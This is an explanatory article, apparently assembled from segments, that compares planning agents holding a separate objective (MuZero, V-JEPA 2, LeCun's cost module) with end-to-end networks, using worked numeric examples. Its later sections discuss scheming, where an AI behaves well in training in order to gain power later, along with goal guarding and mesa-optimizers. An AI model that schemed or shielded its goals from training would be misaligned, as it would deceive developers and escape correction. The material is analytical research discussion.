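# Planning agents with a designated objective compared with networks that learn their objectives end-to-end

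## Two ways to build an agent that has a goal

An artificial agent is a program that receives observations from an environment, such as a game board, a robot's camera or a user's message, and responds with actions. People usually build agents to achieve a goal, such as winning a game or crossing a room. There are two broad ways to build such an agent. Designers can dedicate one part of the program to scoring outcomes and attach a planner that searches for actions leading to high scores. Or they can train a single neural network, a large function with adjustable numerical weights, to produce good actions directly, and let training determine how the network works internally.

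The planning design has an identifiable part that holds the goal. Developers don't build such a part into the single network, and researchers disagree about whether training would produce one anyway. This disagreement matters in practice because some arguments that advanced AI systems might deceive their developers depend on the assumption that a system's goal is separate from the machinery pursuing it.

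### Reward, return and value

Both designs are easiest to describe in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, reward is also the field's standard way of writing down a goal: a function assigns a number to each possible experience, and the goal is to accumulate as much reward as possible. A reward function that depends only on the latest step cannot express every goal. Abel and Ho report a 2021 proof that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such function reproduces.

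What training tries to raise is the total, not the single reward. The *return* from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The same sum can be written Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁: the return now is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

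A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state under a given policy. A state's value often differs from its reward. For example, a square next to the prize may give no reward and still have a high value, because the prize is one step away.

A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. A *planner* uses the world model to try out sequences of actions without taking them, adds up the reward each would bring, and returns the first action of the best sequence. A fully factored agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function as separate parts. Its owner can replace the reward function without changing the other parts, or keep the same goal and replace the world model when the agent moves to a new building. The reward function is a *designated objective*, a component that the designers reserved for scoring outcomes and that the planner uses when the agent acts. MuZero,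 DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, has a similar design, but most of what its parts contain is learned in training.

An end-to-end network has no such division. It passes observations through layers of weights and outputs an action. During training, gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to every weight to improve performance, and the reward determines what those changes are. After training, the network can run without computing reward. Engineers also use "end-to-end" for any system whose parts train jointly, which would include MuZero. This section makes a narrower distinction, based on whether the designers reserved a component for an objective that a planner consults.

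### A corridor with five cells

One example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in one of the three middle cells and can step left or right. The episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

From cell 4 the agent can collect the reward on its next step, so the best achievable value there is 1. From cell 3 the reward comes one step later, so the value is 0.9. From cell 2 the value is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

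Two agents start in cell 3. The first is a planner with a map of the corridor and a reward function that gives 1 for reaching cell 5. It calculates that stepping right leads to a cell worth 1, or 0.9 after discounting, while stepping left leads to a cell worth 0.81, or 0.729 after discounting, so it steps right. The second follows a policy, learned over many episodes, of stepping right in cells 2, 3 and 4. Both agents take the same path and get the same return.

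Then the experimenter moves the reward to cell 1 and edits the planner's reward function to match.

| Value at γ = 0.9 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in cell 5, both agents | end | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | end |
| Reward in cell 1, planner | end | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | end |
| Reward in cell 1, old policy | end | 0 | 0 | 0 | end |

The planner now computes a higher value for left (0.9) than for right (0.729), so it turns left on its next move, even though it has never collected a reward at that end. The policy still steps right and earns nothing. None of its three entries specifies a reward, so it has no separate goal to edit, and the entries themselves have to change. Further training would correct them, but only after the agent finds the reward in cell 1, which it can't do unless the training procedure makes it try moves other than stepping right.

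The planner changed course only because somebody edited its reward function. If the reward had moved without that edit, the planner would have kept walking right, because it plans using the reward function and not the actual rewards in the corridor. A policy can also be less rigid than this one. *Reinforcement Learning* describes goal-conditioned policies, which take a description of the goal as an extra input. A network trained with the reward sometimes at one end and sometimes at the other, and with a marker showing which, could turn round when the marker changed, even with no planner inside it.

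Psychologists use much the same test on animals, called reward devaluation, which Abel and Ho present as the way to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever came back, no longer delivering pellets, the injected rats pressed it less from the first trials, although pressing had never made them ill. A year later Adams found this effect in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but hardly at all in rats that had made 500, apparently because long practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

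Beren Millidge gave these two kinds of computation general names in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. *Direct optimisation* searches for a good answer to the present situation at the moment of choice. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined moves and averages the scores found below each one. *Amortised optimisation* learns a mapping from situations to answers from many solved cases and then applies it, which spreads the computation spent on learning over all later uses. A direct optimiser uses reward in its calculations when choosing, while an amortised optimiser uses it only for updates during training. Millidge also expects the two to fail differently. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can do things unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its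 network generalises from the cases it learned on.

Most working planners mix the two, using a learned value function to replace the part of the search that would take too much computation. Suppose a planner in the corridor has the corrected reward function but looks only one step ahead, and relies on values it learned when the reward was in cell 5 for everything beyond that. In cell 3 it finds no reward on either side, and the old values are 1 for cell 4 and 0.81 for cell 2, so it steps right. In cell 4 the corrected function gives no reward for entering cell 5, so it steps back, and it keeps moving between the two cells indefinitely. Looking two steps ahead is enough to prevent this.

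### What "being told" can mean

The claim that somebody told the planner its goal and nobody told the policy combines three separate facts about the planner. First, its designers reserved a component for the objective. Second, that component holds the actual reward, in this case because the designers wrote it in, though in most modern systems it is trained to fit the rewards the agent has received. Finally, a search uses that component when the agent acts. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, and several well-known systems have only two.

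*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, a DeepMind agent with a separate component for predicting reward, trained on real reward. This component, a small network, took three recent frames of a game and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The agent did not use the prediction in any search. Training the predictor served only to improve the visual features it shared with the rest of the agent, so deleting it after training would not have changed the agent's actions.

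Dreamer is a less clear-cut case. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose world model includes a reward predictor. During training, the world model generates short imagined sequences, the predictor scores them, and a policy network learns from the scores. When the agent acts in the real environment, it uses only the policy network, "without lookahead planning". Editing the predictor would therefore not change the agent's behaviour until it had trained again. The newer Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also trains its policy inside a world model to which the designers have added a reward model. Neither version has a designated objective in the strict sense, because neither uses its reward component when choosing actions.

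Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a system with the opposite gap. Their network computes a grid of numbers from its observation, the "reward image", and passes it to a block of layers that runs a classic planning procedure called value iteration. Where moves have certain outcomes, the procedure repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. In the corridor, starting from zero, the first round gives cell 4 its value of 1, the second gives cell 3 its 0.9, and the third gives cell 2 its 0.81. A further layer turns the finished values into an action. So there is a reserved place, and a search consults it. But nothing trains the reward image to match the real reward. Gradient descent adjusts it along with everything else so that the final actions come out right, and Tamar and colleagues point out that the rewards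 it holds need not be the true ones, so long as planning on them helps.

In the remaining case, the designers set aside no part of the network for a search or an objective, and training produced both. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches for good weights. If it finds a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer* and the objective it searches with its *mesa-objective*. In Millidge's terms, amortised training has produced a direct optimiser inside the network.

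The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, because the person who designed it did the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which is the objective a system's behavior appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense. The programmers don't choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red, and the difference shows only when it meets a blue door.

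### Goals as parts and goals as descriptions

A *goal component* is a part of a system that holds what the system pursues and that could change while the rest keeps working. The corridor planner has one, as the edit to its reward function showed. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this part the "goal slot" and the rest the "goal-pursuing engine". Carlsmith calls a system clean if it divides neatly into these two parts. In a messy system, the pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, so its goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum, suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle, and admits to not being fully clear about the distinction.

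*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the term *goal realism* for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, meaning that the system contains a goal that causes its behaviour. On the opposing view, *goal reductionism*, the system learns many responses to particular contexts, and a goal is a way of summarising them that observers may or may not find useful. A reductionist would say of the corridor policy that "it wants to reach cell 5" is shorthand for three entries that all read "right". Realism does not strictly require a separate goal component, since a goal might be a real cause and still be spread through the whole network. The claim that there is such a component is stronger, but it is easier to test because one can try to change the component and see how the behaviour changes.

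Attempts to measure goal-directedness divide in a similar way. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) distinguish behavioural approaches, which measure how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does, from mechanistic ones, which look for the goal in the system's internal states. They find problems with both. If a maze contains no cheese, anything a mouse does there is equally consistent with pursuing cheese. Researchers using either approach must also determine which of several similar goals they have found, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure.

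These views matter most in the debate about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. According to one prominent argument, the counting argument, a system that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-range goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are more ways to be a schemer, so other things equal one should expect training to produce one. This argument assumes that the goal can vary while the planning machinery stays the same. Belrose and Pope argue that it takes goal realism for granted, because if goals only summarise behaviour, one cannot start by assigning probabilities to goals independently of behaviour. Carlsmith, who set out the counting argument, notes that other arguments about scheming also rely partly on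 separating the goal from the planning machinery. In some, a small adjustment by gradient descent turns an honest system into a schemer. This is plausible if the adjustment can replace the goal and the same machinery then pursues the new one, but less so if it must change the system's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. Carlsmith's *The goal guarding hypothesis* examines the idea that once a goal already points at high reward, training stops altering it and improves only the planning machinery. This idea also makes most sense when the two are separable. Carlsmith does not conclude that systems without this separation are safe, since humans lack it too and some of them still seek power.

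## How planning agents use a designated objective

Some planners learn their designated objective by predicting the rewards they received in training. Others get it from outside, as a formula, a picture of the desired result or a separate scoring network. The source of the objective affects how easily someone can change the goal without breaking the rest of the agent.

MuZero is a well-known planner that pursues a designated objective using a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of it on three board games and 57 Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a simulator that implemented the rules of each game. MuZero instead plans with a model it learns from experience.

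### MuZero's three functions

The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. For Atari, its input is the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

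s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here o stands for observations, a for actions, and k for the number of imagined moves, so s⁰ is the present and s² is two moves ahead. MuZero applies h once per real move, then looks ahead by applying g repeatedly, without producing any picture of the future board or screen.

In MuZero, the designated objective is r, the predicted reward. A single network, g, produces r and the next hidden state as separate outputs. An experimenter who wanted to change MuZero's goal could override r, but could not replace the reward network because there isn't a separate one.

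### Searching the tree

Before each real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. For each branch, the search stores the number of visits (N), the average return below it (Q), the probability the policy gave it (P), the predicted reward and the next hidden state. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages.

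The first is selection. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

until it reaches a branch it has not tried. The sum runs over all actions b in state s, and c starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly as visits accumulate. Q raises the score of actions that have led to high returns so far. The remaining term raises the score of actions that have a high probability under the policy and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits to an action mount up.

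In the expansion step, MuZero then calls g once to get the reward and hidden state at the end of the path, calls f once to get the policy and value for that state, and adds the state to the tree.

The last stage is backup, in which the search works out a return for the whole path. For a path of l moves, this is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

This has the same form as the return defined earlier, except that all the rewards are predictions and a single value estimate replaces the rewards after move l. The search averages G into Q for the first action on the path. It does the same for each later action, counting only the rewards from that action onwards.

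Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. The agent then picks an action at random in proportion to the visit counts, or takes the most visited one. Schrittwieser's *MuZero Intuition* (2020) explains that rewards differ greatly in size between games, so the search rescales Q to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest estimates in the tree. Doubling every predicted reward and value would therefore leave the agent's choice unchanged.

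### A tree two moves deep

Suppose an agent can go left or right, then up or down. The discount factor is 0.9. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 for left and 0.5 for right. It predicts a reward of 1 for going up after left, and 0 for going up after right. The prediction function gives the state after left a value of 0.5 and every other state a value of 0. The search has run four simulations, two through each first move.

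| Path | Return with the original prediction | Return after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Left, up | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0 |
| Right | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, up | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Q for left** | **0.675** | **0.225** |
| **Q for right** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

If the policy gives both first moves a probability of 0.5, the exploration term is about 0.42 for each, so the fifth simulation takes the move with the higher Q. With the original prediction, that move is left. If the search stopped there, left would have three visits and right two, and an agent that takes the most visited action would go left.

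Now an experimenter overrides the predicted reward for going up after left, changing it from 1 to 0, and leaves the hidden states, the policy and the value function unchanged. The average for left drops below the average for right, so the fifth simulation goes right, and the agent does too.

As in the corridor, value estimates that reflect the old reward can cancel out such an edit. If the state reached by going left had a value of 1.2 instead of 0.5, going left would have averaged 0.54 even after the edit, and the agent would still have gone left.

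### What the designers fixed and what training filled in

MuZero stores the games it plays. In training, it takes a stretch of a stored game, runs its model forward for K = 5 steps using the actions that the agent really took, and adjusts all three functions together to reduce

L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The target for the predicted reward is u, the reward that the game actually gave. The target for the value is

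zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

which adds up the next n real rewards and then uses ν, the value that the search estimated for the state reached at that point. The target for the policy is π, the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

The network helps to produce the search results that serve as its policy target. Schrittwieser wrote in reply to a reader that the network can still improve because the search combines many value estimates and so arrives at a better policy than the network's first guess. Training then moves the first guess towards that better policy. In Beren Millidge's terms, the search is a direct optimiser, and the network is an amortised optimiser that learns from the cases the search has solved.

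By the end of training, the policy has absorbed much of the benefit of search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves from the policy alone. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. In Go, by contrast, performance kept improving up to ten seconds of search per move, although the network had trained with about a tenth of a second. An agent that acts from its policy alone does not use r, so how much MuZero's designated objective matters in practice depends on how much it searches and how much the search changes the policy's initial choice.

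MuZero's designers decided where the network would output the predicted reward, r, what r would be trained to match, and how the search would use it. They did not specify which events in a game earn reward; the network learned this by fitting r to the rewards that the agent observed in training. For an event that never occurred in training, r is whatever the network extrapolates.

### When the only reward comes at the end

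In Go, chess and shogi, the reward is 0 until the last move, when it becomes 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. For most of a game, the correct prediction for every reward on a path is therefore 0, and because future rewards are not discounted, the backup formula reduces to G = vˡ. The objective then enters planning through the value function, which is trained to predict the final result of the game.

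AlphaZero kept a small hand-supplied objective in its search. Whenever the search reached a finished game, the simulator supplied the true result. MuZero always uses the value from its network, even for finished games. Its search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value.

This makes the goal harder to edit than in the two-move tree. Changing the predicted reward for a win to −1 would have little effect until late in the game, because all earlier choices depend on v. Reversing the sign of v would give a rough version of the goal of losing. But a goal such as winning by exactly two points cannot be recovered from v, since v estimates only who will win. The experimenter would have to train a new value function, perhaps on stored games rescored under the new goal.

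### A model that predicts value instead of observations

MuZero's training targets also determine what its world model contains. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. The loss does not require it to match the real state of the game or to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory behind models of this kind.

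Their definition uses the Bellman update, one step of the calculation by which a planner values a state. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

where the policy picks the action A, S′ is the next state and E is the average over the possibilities. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

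A model can pass this test while predicting the wrong outcomes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and v is 0 at X and 1 at Y. A model that always predicts a third state Z, where v is 0.5, gives the same update as the true dynamics, provided it also predicts the right reward. If v is the only function that matters, the mistake has no effect on the update. But if we add a second function that is 1 at both X and Y and 0 at Z, the model gives the wrong update for it and is no longer equivalent.

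Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until, if the true model is available, only that one is left. They also bounded how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. In a world with five states and two actions, like the corridor, the probabilities of moving between states involve 40 free numbers. Two suitably different policies and three independent value functions leave at most 20 of these free, and using five value functions instead of three leaves none.

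Learning a value-equivalent model lets a network of limited size use its capacity to model what affects the return and ignore the rest. Grimm and colleagues showed that the usual method, fitting the most likely model of state transitions, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. They place both MuZero and value iteration networks among the methods based on value equivalence.

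A value-equivalent model is only good for the functions it was built to serve, so changing the goal can be difficult. If the colour of a door never affected the reward, the hidden state may contain no trace of it, and a new reward function about red doors would have nothing to work with. The goal has its own output in MuZero, but it has also shaped the model that the planner uses to pursue it. Even for the original goal, the model can match the game only loosely. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that imagined hidden states drift away from the ones that h computes from real observations.

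### Planning with a cost from outside

Engineers built planners with designated objectives long before reward predictors existed. In *model-predictive control*, the designer writes a cost function, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a target plus a penalty for the energy it uses. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, carries out only the first action, observes the new situation and plans again. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward with the opposite sign.

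A designer can write the objective as a formula when the relevant quantities can be measured. "The cup is in the drawer" is hard to express in joint angles and camera pixels, so newer systems let the user show the robot a photograph of the finished job. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one of these systems, V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for a robot arm. An encoder already trained on video turns each camera image into a grid of features. A second network, with about 300 million weights, predicts how those features will change when the arm moves. It learned to do this from about 62 hours of robot video, without rewards, task descriptions or any record of which attempts succeeded.

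The objective enters only when the robot has something to do. The encoder turns the goal photograph into features z_g, and the planner looks for actions â that minimise

E(â) = ‖P(â; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here s is the arm's current position, z is its encoded camera view, and P is the world model's prediction of the features after the actions. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted features and the goal features.

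The planner minimises the objective with the cross-entropy method. It draws random candidates from a bell curve, scores them, moves and narrows the curve to fit the best ones, and repeats. In one set of experiments, it drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action.

The researchers tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an end-to-end network that takes the goal image as an extra input, succeeded in 15%, 0%, 15% and 10% of trials on those four tasks. The planner did better on all four, but the two systems also differed in their training data and visual networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a separate objective.

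For the longest task, picking and placing an object, the experimenters also supplied three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner switched between them on a fixed schedule. With only the final image, it would have had to choose moves that at first take the arm further from the goal. The experimenters therefore did the long-range planning, and the planner used the objective to choose the moves toward each image.

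Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models of up to 8 billion weights on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, and planned towards a single goal image. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion weights and enough training could solve object-handling tasks that required planning beyond the next immediate gain. With smaller models, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped the object. Every model used the same encoder and the same measure of distance to the goal features. Only the world model changed, so the robots became better at pursuing a goal whose definition stayed fixed.

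The distance to a photograph is still only a stand-in for what the user wants. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (Bui, Pippos and Dayoub, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should put a cube in a drawer. One candidate plan grasps the cube, while another leaves it where it is and moves the arm into the pose shown in the goal photograph. The second plan gets the better score because the arm takes up much of the image. Bui and colleagues corrected this without retraining the world model, by measuring distance only in a part of the feature space that captures slow changes. When they used the new score to steer existing robot policies, the success rate rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 15 combinations of policy and task, and did not fall in any of them.

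*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) deals with a related problem. The usual cost in its setting averages squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so the paper replaces it with a learned cost and keeps the encoder and world model fixed. In both projects, the researchers could change the objective without changing anything else because the world model had never depended on it. MuZero's model learns from reward, so changing the objective might require changing the model too.

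### LeCun's cost module

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed building general-purpose AI around this kind of planner. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. One module perceives the current state, another predicts future states, and a third proposes actions. The cost module outputs a single number for the agent's "level of discomfort", and a fifth module stores recent states and their costs. The sixth, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task at hand.

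The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a behavioural rule, and the designers hard-wire it so that training cannot alter it. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. These correspond roughly to MuZero's reward and value, but MuZero has to learn its reward predictor. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) emphasise that the agent's cost function is known, unlike the reward function in reinforcement learning, so the agent can work out the cost of an action without taking it. They also suggest that changes in the critic could represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

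Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost protects only part of the objective. When the important costs lie beyond the planner's horizon, its choices depend on the critic, just as MuZero's choices in the middle of a Go game depend on its learned value estimate, v. The critic can be wrong even if the intrinsic cost is exactly what the designers intended.

*World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, presented a newer version with a task objective and separate guardrail objectives that implement safety constraints. The agent plans on several levels, each of which generates subgoals for the level below. LeCun's example is a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris, which produces the subgoal of getting to the airport. A lower level then works out how to go down to the street and take a taxi. The designer supplies only the top objective and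 the guardrails, and the planner derives the rest.

The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that such a design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. A separate module gives designers a definite place to put a goal, but they still have to write the goal, and a formula for kindness is much harder to find than one for battery charge or collisions.

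### Language models with a search on top

In his lecture, LeCun contrasts planners with agents built on language models, which he says map a situation directly to an action without any means of predicting the result. But developers can add a search to a language model and give that search a designated objective.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, a separate reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. More elaborate versions run a tree search, using the reward model as MuZero uses its value function. They score unfinished answers, discard the weak ones and have the language model continue the others.

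Replacing the reward model with one that gives high scores to short answers would immediately change the system's output without changing any weights in the language model. The objective's influence is limited because it can only select among answers that the language model has written. If the language model writes only one answer (n = 1), the objective has no influence. If developers use a reward model to train the language model but leave it out when the model runs, the result is an end-to-end network in the sense used here.

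### Designs between a planner and a policy

Dreamer, Thinker and value iteration networks each contain some parts of a planner, but the objective plays a different role in each when the agent acts.

Dreamer uses its reward model to train a policy on imagined sequences. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts this with planning at the moment of decision and warns that errors in the world model can build up over an imagined sequence and distort what the policy learns. Dreamer 4, the newest version, learned entirely from recorded play to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

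The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* is designed to keep the goal out of its world model. The parts of the network that choose actions and predict reward receive a description of the current task, but the part that predicts the future has no access to it. The task can therefore affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. During the last phase of training, the world model stays frozen while the policy learns to raise the predicted reward.

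The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to plan through training. It typically takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model before each real one. At every imaginary step, it chooses an action to try and decides whether to return to the starting point. It receives the predicted reward and value of the imagined state, along with summaries such as the average and highest return found so far. It has to learn how to use these numbers, and could learn something like MuZero's tree search or learn to ignore the world model.

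Only real rewards count in the agent's training, so it gains nothing by finding imaginary sequences that merely look good. Chung and colleagues also tried giving the agent a bonus for finding high predicted returns, but this made little difference. They tested the design on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. After 50 million frames, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. The world model clearly helped, but the success rate does not show how much the agent relied on predicted rewards rather than on the predicted states or suggested actions it also received.

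Value iteration networks reverse this arrangement by fixing the planning procedure and learning the objective. In their main maze experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the network without giving it any rewards. It learned to imitate the best moves on maps that showed the obstacles and the destination, and gradient descent had to find a reward image that made the built-in planner produce those moves. The trained networks did better on new maps than ordinary networks without the planning layers. An experimenter could change the agent's next move by editing the reward image, but would first have to find out what its numbers meant.

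| Design | Part reserved for reward | How training fills it | Does the agent use it when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | A reward model attached to the world model | By fitting recorded rewards | No, the policy acts alone |
| Thinker | Predicted rewards from a learned world model | By fitting real rewards | It receives them at each imaginary step and learns whether and how to use them |
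| Value iteration network | A reward image inside the policy network | By whatever makes the final actions come out right | Yes, the built-in planner runs on it before every move |

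## The case that training will not build a separate goal component

In the designs described so far, engineers decided where the objective would go. A network trained only to output actions or text has no designated place for an objective, and some researchers argue that gradient descent is unlikely to create one. Their main reason is that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it takes resources the network could otherwise use to perform the task.

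Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that an agent whose goal can be replaced at any time has to keep information that its present goal doesn't require, because another goal might. It also has to forgo shortcuts that work only for the present goal. For example, a robot that only ever delivers post to the third floor can memorise one route, but a robot that might be sent on any errand needs a map of the whole building and has to work out a new route each time. Millidge connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems does worse on others.

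Millidge's claim is about swapping goals in a running system, not about which goals designers could build in from the start. Millidge also treats separation as a matter of degree and places both humans and large neural networks somewhere short of full separation.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes Millidge's argument and adds that, in engineering, training a whole network for a task generally works better than composing it from separately trained, reusable modules. Belrose and Pope conclude that future AI systems probably won't have a separate goal component. They also use an imagined hospital planner to argue that even an explicit inner objective doesn't necessarily determine what a system does.

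The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, both aims produce the same snaps and the same number of meals, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce behaviour that works in the situations the system is likely to meet.

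The case against a goal component then has four premises:

1. A separate goal component is useful only if the rest of the system can serve more than one goal.
2. Machinery that can serve many goals costs more to learn and run than machinery specialised for one.
3. Training rewards performance on the goals it covers and gives no credit for the ability to pursue others.
4. Networks trained as a whole usually outperform systems assembled from separately trained modules.

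If all four hold, one should expect gradient descent to mix the goal with the machinery that pursues it.

### The price of flexibility

A goal component could help a network even if its goal never changed, so the premise about usefulness is too strong. Suppose many parts of a Sokoban network use information about which square a box is heading for. Computing this once and sharing the result may take fewer weights than computing it separately in each part. The opposing case, that training favours compact solutions and therefore general-purpose search, builds on this possibility.

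The premise that a policy takes less memory and computation than a planner holds for a single goal but weakens as the number of goals grows. Take a world with 100 situations and 4 actions, in which an action always has the same outcome in a given situation. A policy for one goal is a table of 100 entries, one action per situation. A planner needs a table of 400 entries for the outcome of each action in each situation, plus one entry for the goal. For one goal, the policy is about a quarter of the size, and it is faster because it needs no search. But each further goal adds 100 entries to the policy tables and only one to the planner's. With four goals the totals are 400 and 404, and with five they are 500 and 405. Neural networks can share structure between goals, so the planner would become smaller at a different number of goals, but the same trade-off applies.

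Variation in the environment matters as well as variation in the goal. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random positions in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, because going right no longer always led to the coin.

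### Systems trained on many goals

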